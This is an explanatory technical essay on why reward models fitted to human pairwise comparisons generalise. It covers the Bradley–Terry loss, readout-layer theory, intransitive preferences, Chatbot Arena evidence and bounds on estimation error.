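# Why reward models trained on human comparisons generalise: theory of the readout layer and the features beneath it

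## How a reward model is built from comparisons, and what it means for it to generalise

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. In practice it is a large neural network that developers fit to human judgements about which of two responses is better. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for bringing a language model's behaviour closer to what people want. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe three stages of RLHF in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers written by people. They then collect comparisons between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model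 (called the "policy" in that field) so that its responses earn higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started.

Training the reward model is ordinary supervised learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that keeping this step separate from policy training lets developers evaluate the reward model in isolation. That evaluation matters because the policy will produce many responses that no annotator has seen, and only the reward model scores them. A reward model generalises to the extent that it scores such responses correctly. Because nobody can observe the true score, researchers have to define "correctly", and they use several definitions that do not agree.

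### What annotators provide

One comparison consists of a prompt x and two responses, y+ and y−, where a person preferred y+ to y−. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public data set of human feedback, in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator chose the longer answer. We cannot tell from this choice whether the annotator preferred the answer for its correctness, its length or its caution, and a great many scoring rules would rank the two responses the same way.

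Developers collect choices because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one or give calibrated marks. In early work on language models, people picked from four completions, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023). Later projects moved to pairs. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, annotators ranked K responses to each prompt. The training procedure then split each ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of four responses gives six comparisons (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*).

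The chapter on preference data in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes interfaces where annotators use a five-point or eight-point scale to mark how strongly they prefer one answer. Developers commonly reduce this mark to a binary choice before training, which discards the strength of the preference. Lambert also stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen; both may be wrong.

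### From a difference in score to a probability

Annotators disagree with each other and make mistakes, so a model of their choices has to deal in probabilities. Nearly all reward modelling uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a score r(x, y) and that a person prefers y to y′ with probability

sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

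Suppose a reward model gives one response a score of 3.7 and another a score of 2.7. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73. The model therefore predicts that about 73 annotators in 100 will choose the response with the higher score.

To fit the scores, developers look for the function r that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If annotators choose independently, the probability of the whole data set is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns a maximum into a minimum. Each comparison then contributes the loss

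−log sigmoid(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)).

| Score of y+ minus score of y− | Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Size of the loss's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The last column shows how strongly gradient descent widens the gap between the two scores. This strength equals one minus the predicted probability. Pairs that the model already orders correctly and with confidence therefore have little effect on training, while a pair that it confidently orders the wrong way round has nearly the maximum effect.

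### What comparisons cannot determine

The scores enter the loss only through their difference. Changing scores of 3.7 and 2.7 to 103.7 and 102.7 leaves the predicted probability, the loss and the slope the same, so the absolute level of the reward cannot be determined from comparisons, however many there are. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt x, adding any function of x alone to the scores also changes nothing. A score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another is therefore not evidence that the first response is better.

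Annotators' mistakes help reveal the size of a reward difference. If 73% of people prefer y, the Bradley–Terry model puts the difference at 1; if 88% do, it puts it at 2. If every annotator always picked the better response, a true difference of 0.1 and one of 10 would produce identical data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this for sequences of decisions in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*: noisy comparisons reveal how large reward differences are, while noiseless ones reveal only an order. They add that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. A single judgement on a pair doesn't give a percentage, so a reward model can estimate the difference only by pooling similar pairs, and which pairs count as similar depends on how the model represents text.

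### The backbone and the readout

Developers rarely build that representation from scratch. They take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer with a single output. The pretrained part is the backbone. It turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ(x, y), usually the hidden state at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The new layer, the readout or reward head, is a vector of weights θ, and the reward is the inner product

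r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y).

Liu and colleagues list the length of φ as 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

With this form, the score difference is θ · φ(x, y+) − θ · φ(x, y−) = θ · z, where z = φ(x, y+) − φ(x, y−) is the feature difference. The loss on a pair is then −log sigmoid(θ · z). This is the loss for logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with z as the input and no intercept.

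A toy case with three features shows what a model can learn from a single pair. Let θ = (0.4, −0.7, 1.2), φ(x, y+) = (2, 1, 3) and φ(x, y−) = (1, 1, 2.5). The rewards are 3.7 and 2.7, as before, and z = (1, 0, 0.5). One step of gradient descent with step size 1 adds 0.27 · z to θ, giving about (0.67, −0.7, 1.33). The score difference rises from 1 to 1.34 and the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.79. The second weight does not change, because both responses have the same value of the second feature. If no pair in the data set differed in that feature, the second weight would stay undetermined, and a later pair that did differ in it would receive a more or less arbitrary score. Zhu and colleagues remove the harmless part of this ambiguity by requiring the entries of θ to sum to zero, but only better data can resolve the rest.

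### Which parts training changes

Theories of reward models differ in how much of the model they let training change. In the simplest setting, the backbone is frozen and training adjusts only θ. Because the features are fixed, the problem is exactly logistic regression and the loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Zhu and colleagues assume known, fixed features throughout their analysis. They note in a footnote that they hold φ fixed for simplicity, although OpenAI could train it further during reward learning for InstructGPT.

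Practitioners usually train the backbone and the readout together, end to end. The feature vector φ of a given response then changes during training, so the inputs to the regression shift while it is being fitted. This change in φ is called feature learning. The problem is no longer convex, and most of the classical guarantees no longer apply. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, make feature learning tractable by first training the features with the readout frozen, then freezing the features and fitting the readout.

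A more abstract approach ignores the division altogether. It treats the reward as some member of a class of functions, such as all networks of a certain shape, and bounds the error by a measure of how rich the class is. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a bound of this kind. In their synthetic experiments the true reward is the cosine similarity between a network's representation of the prompt and its representation of the response, a formula with no linear readout in it. (Implicit reward models, which take the score from the log-probability a language model gives the response, have no separate reward head either.)

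### Four measures of success

Let r* be the true reward, supposing there is one, and r̂ the fitted reward.

Parameter error is the distance between the fitted weights θ̂ and the true weights θ*. It is meaningful only when the features are fixed, because weights over different features can't be compared. Statisticians often use a weighted version, the square root of the average of ((θ̂ − θ*) · z)² over the training pairs. This measures how far off the model's score differences are on pairs like those in the training set. It ignores error in any direction where z is zero for every training pair, like the second weight in the toy case.

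Error in reward differences does not refer to weights, so it applies to any network. The margin of a pair is its true reward difference, r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′). Pukdee and colleagues average the squared gap between the fitted difference and the margin over test pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two independently drawn responses from a test distribution. That distribution need not match the training data, and in RLHF it usually will not, because the policy's responses change as the policy is trained.

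Ranking accuracy, the measure benchmarks mostly report, is the share of unseen pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. The right order can mean either the order under the true reward or the one human labelers chose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the true rewards in every test pair differed by 1, even the true reward would match only 73% of fresh human choices.

Policy regret is the true reward lost by acting on r̂ instead of r*. Zhu and colleagues compute it for a greedy policy, which answers each prompt with the response that r̂ scores highest. Policy regret comes closest to what developers care about, but it takes the most resources to measure.

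A reward model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in the pair's reward difference is smaller than the true margin, and Pukdee and colleagues build their accuracy guarantee on that fact. But correct ordering doesn't imply accurate margins. A model that divides every true reward by a thousand has perfect ranking accuracy, yet it underestimates every margin by 99.9%. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy arbitrarily slowly if it barely separates the responses that the policy is likely to give. Rescaling the scores would fix the shrunken model, but not one whose large differences all lie among responses the policy almost never produces.

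A reward model's accuracy also doesn't determine the regret of a policy that maximises its reward. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible responses, and a reward model ranks them perfectly except that it puts the worst one at the top. It gets 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 98%, but a greedy policy gives the worst response. Another model ranks the best 50 responses correctly and places them above the rest, but reverses the order of the bottom 50. Its accuracy is only 75%, but its greedy policy has no regret.

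A low average error doesn't guarantee a good policy either, because training pushes the policy towards responses with high scores. In the setting that Higuchi and colleagues study, the policy multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r̂/β), where a lower temperature β gives reward more influence. At β = 0.1, an overestimate of 0.5 on one response multiplies that response's weight by e^5, about 148. Zhu and colleagues constructed cases in which the weighted parameter error shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate, but the greedy policy still loses at least 0.1 in true reward, however many comparisons there are.

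These are constructed examples, and in real models the measures move together to some degree. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama-3-instruct-8B, flipping a different share of the training labels for each, and used each model in turn as the true reward for the other nine. Accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with policy performance when the policy picked the best-scoring of n candidate responses, and 0.61 when the researchers trained the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models of similar accuracy still led to quite different regret. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that, with reward models that scored relevance, factuality and completeness, language models did best under reward models of moderate accuracy, not the most accurate ones. Good results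 and theorems about one measure therefore may not carry over to the others, which need to be checked separately.

### The puzzle

Reward models train on little data. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on about 33,000 prompts (Ouyang et al., *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, 2022). Even with four ranked responses per prompt, that would make only about 200,000 comparisons, many of them overlapping. The data sets are small partly because comparisons are expensive; Lambert cites about $500,000 for a smaller data contract. In an experiment with real preference data, Pukdee and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons from each of four data sets.

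The models have far more parameters than there are comparisons to train them on. Llama-3.1-8B, the backbone in that experiment, has about eight billion parameters, or 800,000 for each of the 10,000 comparisons. Each label is a choice between two options and carries at most one bit of information, so all 10,000 labels carry at most 1.25 kilobytes, the size of roughly two hundred words of plain text.

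Even the readout alone, with 4,096 weights, can fit any set of choices on 4,096 pairs, including random ones, as long as the feature differences are linearly independent. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned what people prefer. Lambert reports that practitioners usually make a single pass through the data, which guards against memorisation, but this does not explain why the model should be right about new responses.

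Reward models often rank unseen pairs correctly. Pukdee and colleagues trained only the readout on a frozen backbone, with about two and a half comparisons per trained weight. They tested all four reward models on the same held-out pairs, labelled by a stronger reward model, and ranking accuracy ran from 74% to 82%, against 50% for guessing. When developers train the whole network, the number of comparisons per trained weight falls by a factor of about two million, yet reward models still work well enough to be useful. Counting parameters would lead us to expect failure there, so the explanation must include something else, starting with what φ already encodes from pretraining.

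## What the comparison loss recovers with unlimited data

A reward model could fail on new responses because it saw too few comparisons, or because the network was too small or too hard to train. With unlimited comparisons and a model that could learn to give any score to any response, the remaining error would come from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that one score per response can explain people's choices. Pukdee and colleagues worked out what the training loss recovers in this idealised case, starting from the comparisons alone and without assuming that a true reward exists.

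### When a reward can reproduce people's choices

Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a comparison in the data has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. The conditional preference distribution is the probability that y wins, given that the pair contains y and y′:

ω(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)).

If a pair appears 1,000 times and y wins 730 times, ω is 0.73. Any collection of comparisons defines such a distribution, whether the labels come from people or another model.

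Pukdee and colleagues proved that a reward can reproduce all of these probabilities if and only if the odds factor. There must be a positive function h such that, for every pair in the data,

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′).

The reward is then r = log h. The condition is demanding because odds must multiply along a chain. If annotators prefer A to B by two to one, and B to C by two to one, they must prefer A to C by four to one, or 80% of the time. If they prefer A to C by only two to one, no reward fits all three pairs, even though the majority in each pair agrees with the order A, B, C.

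One way of collecting data guarantees the condition. Suppose a developer draws the winner of each comparison from one distribution, p₊(y | x), and independently draws the loser from another, p₋(y | x). The odds that y beats y′ are then p₊(y | x) p₋(y′ | x) to p₊(y′ | x) p₋(y | x), which factor with h = p₊/p₋, so

r(x, y) = log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ).

If response A makes up 60% of winners and 20% of losers, it gets a reward of log(0.6/0.2) = log 3, about 1.10. If response B makes up 30% of each, it gets log(0.3/0.3) = 0. The model then predicts that A beats B with probability sigmoid(1.10) = 0.75. This matches the data, where A beats B with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and B beats A with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so A wins 0.18/0.24 = 75% of the comparisons between them.

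Developers create this kind of data when they take the good answers from a strong model and the bad ones from a weak model. The reward then measures how much more typical a response is of the strong model than of the weak one, so any feature more common in the strong model's answers raises the reward, including a stock opening phrase.

Independence guarantees the condition but is not required for it. Pukdee and colleagues proved that if a reward can reproduce a set of preferences, some pair of independent distributions would produce the same preferences. The real data may still have arisen differently. In ordinary RLHF, for instance, annotators compare two responses from the same model. Even if they follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, winners and losers are not independent, because a mediocre response tends to win only when its opponent is worse. Pukdee and colleagues nevertheless treat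 strong dependence as a warning sign, for example when an editor produces the winner by correcting the loser. They add that independence may be hard to test in data as high-dimensional as text.

### The nearest Bradley–Terry model

Suppose people choose y over y′ with probability p, and the reward model predicts q. The average loss on this pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). It is lowest when q = p, and even then it is above zero, because nobody can predict a noisy choice perfectly. The excess over that minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

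KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero only when q = p. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Pukdee and colleagues proved that the training loss equals a constant plus a multiple of this divergence averaged over the pairs in the data, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. Minimising the loss therefore gives the member of the Bradley–Terry family with the smallest average divergence from the true preferences, which is called their KL projection onto the family. If the true preferences satisfy the ratio condition, the divergence falls to zero and the model predicts the right probability for practically every pair that annotators compare. Otherwise, training converges to a compromise that gets some of these probabilities wrong.

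At the minimum of the comparison loss, the slope with respect to each response's score is zero. This means that the number of wins the model predicts for a response, added up over its opponents, equals the number it actually has. The model can meet this condition even if its prediction for every individual pair is wrong.

Suppose annotators' preferences form a cycle, in which they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.7, and they compare the three pairs equally often. Each response wins 70% of the time against one opponent and 30% against the other, so it wins half of its comparisons overall. Equal scores reproduce these overall win rates, and because the loss is convex in the scores, no other scores give a lower loss. The fitted model therefore predicts 0.5 for every pair. Its loss is log 2 = 0.693 nats per comparison, against 0.611 for a model that predicted the true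 probabilities, and this gap of 0.082 nats remains however much data the model is trained on.

Equal scores predict choices no better than a coin flip, while scores in the order A, B, C would agree with 70% of choices on two pairs and 30% on the third, or 57% overall. Pooling the votes of three people with different rankings can produce a cycle even when each person is consistent.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection result on synthetic data with a known reward r*, using 16 items that served as both prompts and responses. They made one data set that followed the Bradley–Terry model and another with added cycles. They added the cycles by shifting win probability around loops of three responses, so that each response gained against one opponent exactly what it lost against another. This left every response's total wins, and therefore the best-fitting reward, unchanged. They then trained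 small neural networks on both data sets and averaged the results over five runs.

| Comparisons | Reward error, Bradley–Terry data | Reward error, data with cycles | Probability error, Bradley–Terry data | Probability error, data with cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

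The reward error is the root-mean-square distance from r*, and the probability error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the predicted and true chance that one response beats the other. The learned reward approached r* about equally well in both settings, but with 131,072 comparisons the probability error was still 6.6 points on the data with cycles, against 2.8 on the Bradley–Terry data. The 6.6 is not the exact floor, because the error was still falling slowly, from 7.2 points at 32,768 comparisons. The failure in this experiment is mild because Pukdee and colleagues chose the cycles to keep r* as the target. Real departures from the Bradley–Terry model can also change the fitted reward.

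### How much no reward can represent

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far a set of preferences is from the Bradley–Terry family. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It computes a response's score from the log ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under a fixed reference model. Because DPO applies the same loss to score differences as ordinary reward models do, the core of their analysis also covers those models.

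They work with the log-odds of a preference, f(y, y′) = log(ω/(1 − ω)). Under the Bradley–Terry model this equals r(x, y) − r(x, y′), so the log-odds around any triangle of responses cancel:

f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁) = 0.

The sum on the left is the curl of the triangle. The triangle-curl, I, is the average squared curl over random prompts and triples of responses. Wills and colleagues proved that it is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The earlier example, with odds of two to one on all three pairs and a consistent order, has a curl of log 2 + log 2 − log 2 = 0.69. The cycle has a curl of 3 × 0.847 = 2.54, where 0.847 is the log-odds of 0.7.

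The score differences closest to the true log-odds, in squared error, come from giving each response its average log-odds against a random opponent. The average squared error that remains is I/3. Wills and colleagues used this to bound the excess loss of the best reward in a given class:

excess loss ≤ ⅛ × (squared error in approximating those score differences) + I/24.

If the class contains the ideal scores, only I/24 is left for the cycle. Three responses drawn independently from A, B and C are all different in 2/9 of draws, and the curl is zero in the rest, so I = 2/9 × 2.54² = 1.44 and the bound is 0.060 nats. The exact figure is 0.055, which is two-thirds of 0.082 because a third of independently drawn pairs match a response with itself and contribute nothing. Wills and colleagues also proved a lower bound of δ²I/6, which holds if all the true and predicted probabilities lie between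 δ and 1 − δ. With δ just under 0.3, this is about 0.022 for the cycle.

A larger network can shrink the approximation error towards zero, but it cannot change I, which depends only on people's preferences and on how responses are sampled. For a finite data set, Wills and colleagues add an estimation error that shrinks as comparisons accumulate for a network of fixed size, while I/24 does not change. They also show that ranking accuracy falls short of the best achievable by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. This bound is loose for the cycle, where it allows a shortfall of 41 percentage points but the actual shortfall is 20 (50% against 70%).

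Their analysis excludes pairs on which everyone agrees, since those have infinite log-odds. They leave estimating the triangle-curl from real comparisons to future work, so developers can't yet use this diagnostic on a preference data set.

A better backbone doesn't remove the error either. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study rewards computed from a feature vector φ(x, y) and split the excess loss exactly into an embedding loss and an agreement cost. The embedding loss arises when φ gives identical features to responses that people tell apart. The agreement cost is the divergence between the preferences as they appear through φ and the reward model's predictions.

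Suppose a backbone gives A and C in the cycle the same features. A beats B 70% of the time and C beats B 30% of the time, so through these features B looks evenly matched with both. Equal scores fit that perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and the whole 0.082 nats per comparison is embedding loss. If the backbone instead distinguishes all three responses, the embedding loss is zero but the agreement cost is 0.082 nats, so the total is unchanged.

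Dong and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that richer features reduce the lower bound on the embedding loss but raise the one on the agreement cost. On synthetic data and three real preference data sets, they often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of feature dimensions, and concluded that a representation can be too small or too large. With unlimited data and no restriction on the function that turns features into a reward, however, richer features cannot raise the lowest achievable total loss, because any reward computable from coarse features is also computable from finer ones that keep the same distinctions. The increases they observed probably reflect limited data or imperfect fitting. In the idealised setting, a better backbone can reduce the embedding loss to zero, but the total loss cannot fall below the part due to the preferences themselves.

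### The fitted reward depends on which pairs annotators compare

If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the compared pairs link all the responses, the reward recovered with unlimited data doesn't depend on how often annotators see each pair, because the same reward brings the divergence to zero on every pair. If the model doesn't hold, these frequencies are the weights in the projection, so changing them changes the reward.

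*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which annotators have limited attention. In its model, the log-odds of a choice equal β times the difference in true reward, plus a default tendency unrelated to quality. The multiplier β measures how much attention the difference gets, and it varies from pair to pair. Annotators may overlook a subtle but serious factual error and split almost evenly between the two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that split implies that the responses are nearly equal in quality.

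Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The majority prefers the better option in every pair. But if the three pairs are equally common, the fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so B wrongly ranks first. B wins 64% of its comparisons on average, and A wins 60%. When all pairs are equally common, the fitted order is the order of average win rates, which is also how the Borda count voting rule ranks options.

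If annotators instead compare A with B four times as often as either of the other pairs, the scores become 1.17, 0.93 and 0, and A comes first. The annotators' preferences have not changed, and both fits use unlimited data. A developer's choice of which responses to pair therefore affects what the reward model prefers.

Xing also proved that choice probabilities cannot separate reward, attention and default tendencies, because for any reward, some set of defaults would produce exactly the observed choices. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the model has recovered the reward alone. If every annotator has the same mild liking for a familiar format, and attention is uniform, the Bradley–Terry model can fit perfectly, but the learned reward will include that liking.

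### Evidence that real votes break the model

On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one. The leaderboard gives each model a single Bradley–Terry score. Xing tested whether any set of scores could account for the votes, using 32 models and 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Noise alone would produce some cycles, so Xing simulated votes from the fitted Bradley–Terry model 2,000 times. Cycles accounted for 2.5% of the variation on average in these simulations, and few simulations reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

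The misfit is real but small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits (about 0.0024 nats) per vote, roughly a thirty-fifth of the loss in the 0.7 cycle. Xing estimates that noise accounts for more than half of the 0.0034 bits. The evidence also weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The cycles could come from combining different people's votes on different prompts, even if no one's attention lapsed.

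Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for a more specific failure in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. They tested whether odds multiply along a chain, so that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer, implies this rule for votes between two models. Choice theorists have long expected the rule to fail for near-copies, because people compare two similar options only on the details where they differ, and so choose more decisively than the options' overall scores imply.

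The votes fit this expectation. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues summarise such gaps with a multiplier on the log-odds, set to 1 for unrelated models:

| Relation between the two models | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the same model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 |
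| Different sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 |
| Same developer, different generation | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted 70% chance of winning to 76%. The multiplier for versions drops to about 1.2 when ties are included, and a smaller set of votes from 2025 shows a less certain effect in the same direction. On held-out votes, plain Bradley–Terry scores put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. The correction hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, because most votes compare unrelated models.

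These results are hard to reconcile with Xing's explanation. Limited attention should make pairs that are hard to tell apart look less decisive, but in these results near-copies look more decisive. Both analyses reject a single score per model, but neither establishes why it fails.

They also don't show how badly a reward model is affected, since Arena scores a language model across all prompts and a reward model scores one response to one prompt. Averaging over prompts could create cycles that don't exist on any single prompt, or hide ones that do. Bakshi and colleagues warn that their result may not carry over, and their own checks gave mixed results. In human comparisons of summaries, pairs from the same policy were 1.17 times as decisive as expected, but the effect did not appear in the training portion alone. They also had four language models judge sets of two or three answers. Adding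 a near-copy of one answer raised the log-odds of an unrelated answer over the original by 0.10 when they pooled prompts, but by only 0.03 within a prompt, with an interval that included zero.

Builders of reward models know about the problem and mostly work around it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes human preferences as "often intransitive and context-dependent" and treats the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to them. Its pipeline corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles in conflict with a reward model checked against human-verified data. This changes the preferences in the data, which makes them easier for a scalar reward to fit.

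The alternative, a model that reads both responses and predicts the winner directly, can represent cycles. But as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes, ranking K responses this way takes a number of comparisons proportional to K². For 100 responses, that means 4,950 pairs instead of 100 scores. And if the preferences do form a cycle, no response in it beats all the others.

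## Training only the readout over known features

The errors in the previous section come from the preferences themselves, so more comparisons would not remove them. A limited number of comparisons adds a separate error, which theorists can study by assuming there are no other sources of error. Zhu and colleagues did this in 2023, and papers from 2026 still build on their result.

For simplicity, the analysis holds the feature map φ fixed and assumes that the true reward is linear in it, r*(x, y) = θ* · φ(x, y). It also assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and choose independently. Every feature vector has a norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of at most L, and θ* has a norm of at most B. The estimate θ̂ minimises the comparison loss on n pairs among all readouts with a norm of at most B.

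The result bounds the weighted parameter error, a root-mean-square error in score differences. Let Δ = θ̂ − θ* be the error in the weights, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the feature differences, which is the average of z zᵀ over the training pairs. The weighted error is then

‖Δ‖_Σ = √(Δᵀ Σ Δ).

### Curvature, noise and the resulting bound

The proof starts with the curvature of the loss. For a pair with score difference t = θ · z, the second derivative of the logistic loss is

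p(1 − p) = 1 / (2 + e^t + e^(−t)), where p = sigmoid(t).

It equals 0.25 when t = 0 and about 0.007 when t = 5. Where the curvature is high, a wrong readout raises the loss noticeably, so the data can rule it out. Where it is low, quite different readouts fit almost equally well. Because the norms of θ and φ have limits, t has a limit too, and the curvature never falls below some positive number γ. If g is the gradient of the average loss at the true readout θ*, then

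loss(θ̂) − loss(θ*) − g · Δ ≥ (γ/2) ‖Δ‖²_Σ.

The estimate θ̂ minimises the loss, so loss(θ̂) is at most loss(θ*). Dropping that difference leaves (γ/2) ‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ −g · Δ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the right-hand side by ‖g‖ times ‖Δ‖_Σ, where ‖g‖ is the size of the gradient after rescaling by the inverse of Σ. Dividing through gives

‖Δ‖_Σ ≤ (2/γ) ‖g‖.

With unlimited data g would be zero, and so would the error. With n pairs, g is the average of the feature differences z, each multiplied by a residual: the recorded outcome (1 or 0) minus its true probability. Residuals average out to zero and never exceed 1 in size. After the rescaling, each of the d feature dimensions adds at most about 1/n to ‖g‖², for a total of about d/n. A standard inequality for sums of random terms adds log(1/δ)/n for a guarantee that fails with probability at most δ. Together these steps give the lemma: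 with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) ),

where C is a fixed constant that the lemma leaves unspecified. For 4,096 features, asking for 95% confidence adds only 3 to d. The error falls with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. If some feature combination never varies across the training pairs, Σ has no inverse. Zhu and colleagues then add a small number λ to its diagonal, at the price of an extra λB² under the square root.

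### Directions that no comparison tests

The lemma weights the error by Σ, so it bounds the error only in the directions in which training pairs differ. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The feature difference is always (0, 1) or its negative, so the only nonzero entry of Σ is the one for the second feature. With enough comparisons, we can estimate the second weight as accurately as we like, but we learn nothing about the first.

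This does no harm when ranking these two responses, but a third response with features (0, 1) differs from the first only in the untested feature. Requiring the weights to sum to zero would determine the order of the first and third responses by setting the first weight to minus the second, but this requirement is a convention, not evidence about what people prefer.

For any new pair with feature difference z, the error in its predicted score difference is at most

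‖Δ‖_Σ × √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z).

The second factor is large when the training pairs rarely varied in the direction of z. Suppose a feature is uncorrelated with the others and differs, by one unit, in one of 10,000 training pairs. Its entry in Σ is then 0.0001, and the factor is 100 for a test pair that differs only in that feature, by one unit. A readout with a small average error on the training pairs could be badly wrong on that test pair. The next section discusses connectivity, a single number that measures how well the training pairs cover the directions that matter.

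### What the constant γ does to the bound

The lemma gives the smallest curvature as γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)), which shrinks exponentially as LB grows. The table uses C = 1 and d = 4,096, the feature dimension of Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives an upper limit on the error of a readout with all weights set to zero, since no true score difference can exceed 2LB.

| LB | 1/γ² | d/γ² | Bound with 10,000 comparisons | Error of an all-zero readout, at most |
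|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 106,000 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 2 | 91 | 372,000 | 6.1 | 4 |
| 5 | 22,600 | 93 million | 96 | 10 |
| 10 | 485 million | 2 trillion | 14,000 | 20 |

With 10,000 comparisons, the bound in every row is worse than the guarantee for a readout that has learned nothing. Lowering the bound to 0.5 would take about 424,000 comparisons at LB = 1 and 371 million at LB = 5.

The true figures are worse than the table's. The lemma uses LB, but the proof in the paper's appendix uses 2LB, because the difference between two vectors of norm L can have norm 2L. The lemma's constant is correct only if L bounds the feature differences instead of the features. With the proof's constant, 1/γ² at LB = 1 is the table's figure for LB = 2, and at LB = 5 it is the table's figure for LB = 10.

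Real preferences don't keep LB small either. If 99% of annotators agree on a pair, its true score difference is 4.6, so LB is at least 2.3. It equals 2.3 only if the readout points exactly along that pair's feature difference and the two feature vectors point in opposite directions with the largest allowed norm. Training the backbone can also increase the norm of the hidden states, as a later section describes.

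The lemma explains why a readout eventually converges and which directions it learns, but it cannot explain why reward models work with the amounts of data developers have.

### Rankings of more than two responses

Zhu and colleagues extended the lemma to rankings like those collected for InstructGPT. They used the Plackett–Luce model, in which an annotator picks each response as the best with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, then picks the best of those remaining in the same way, and so on. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the annotator ranks them in that order with probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.49.

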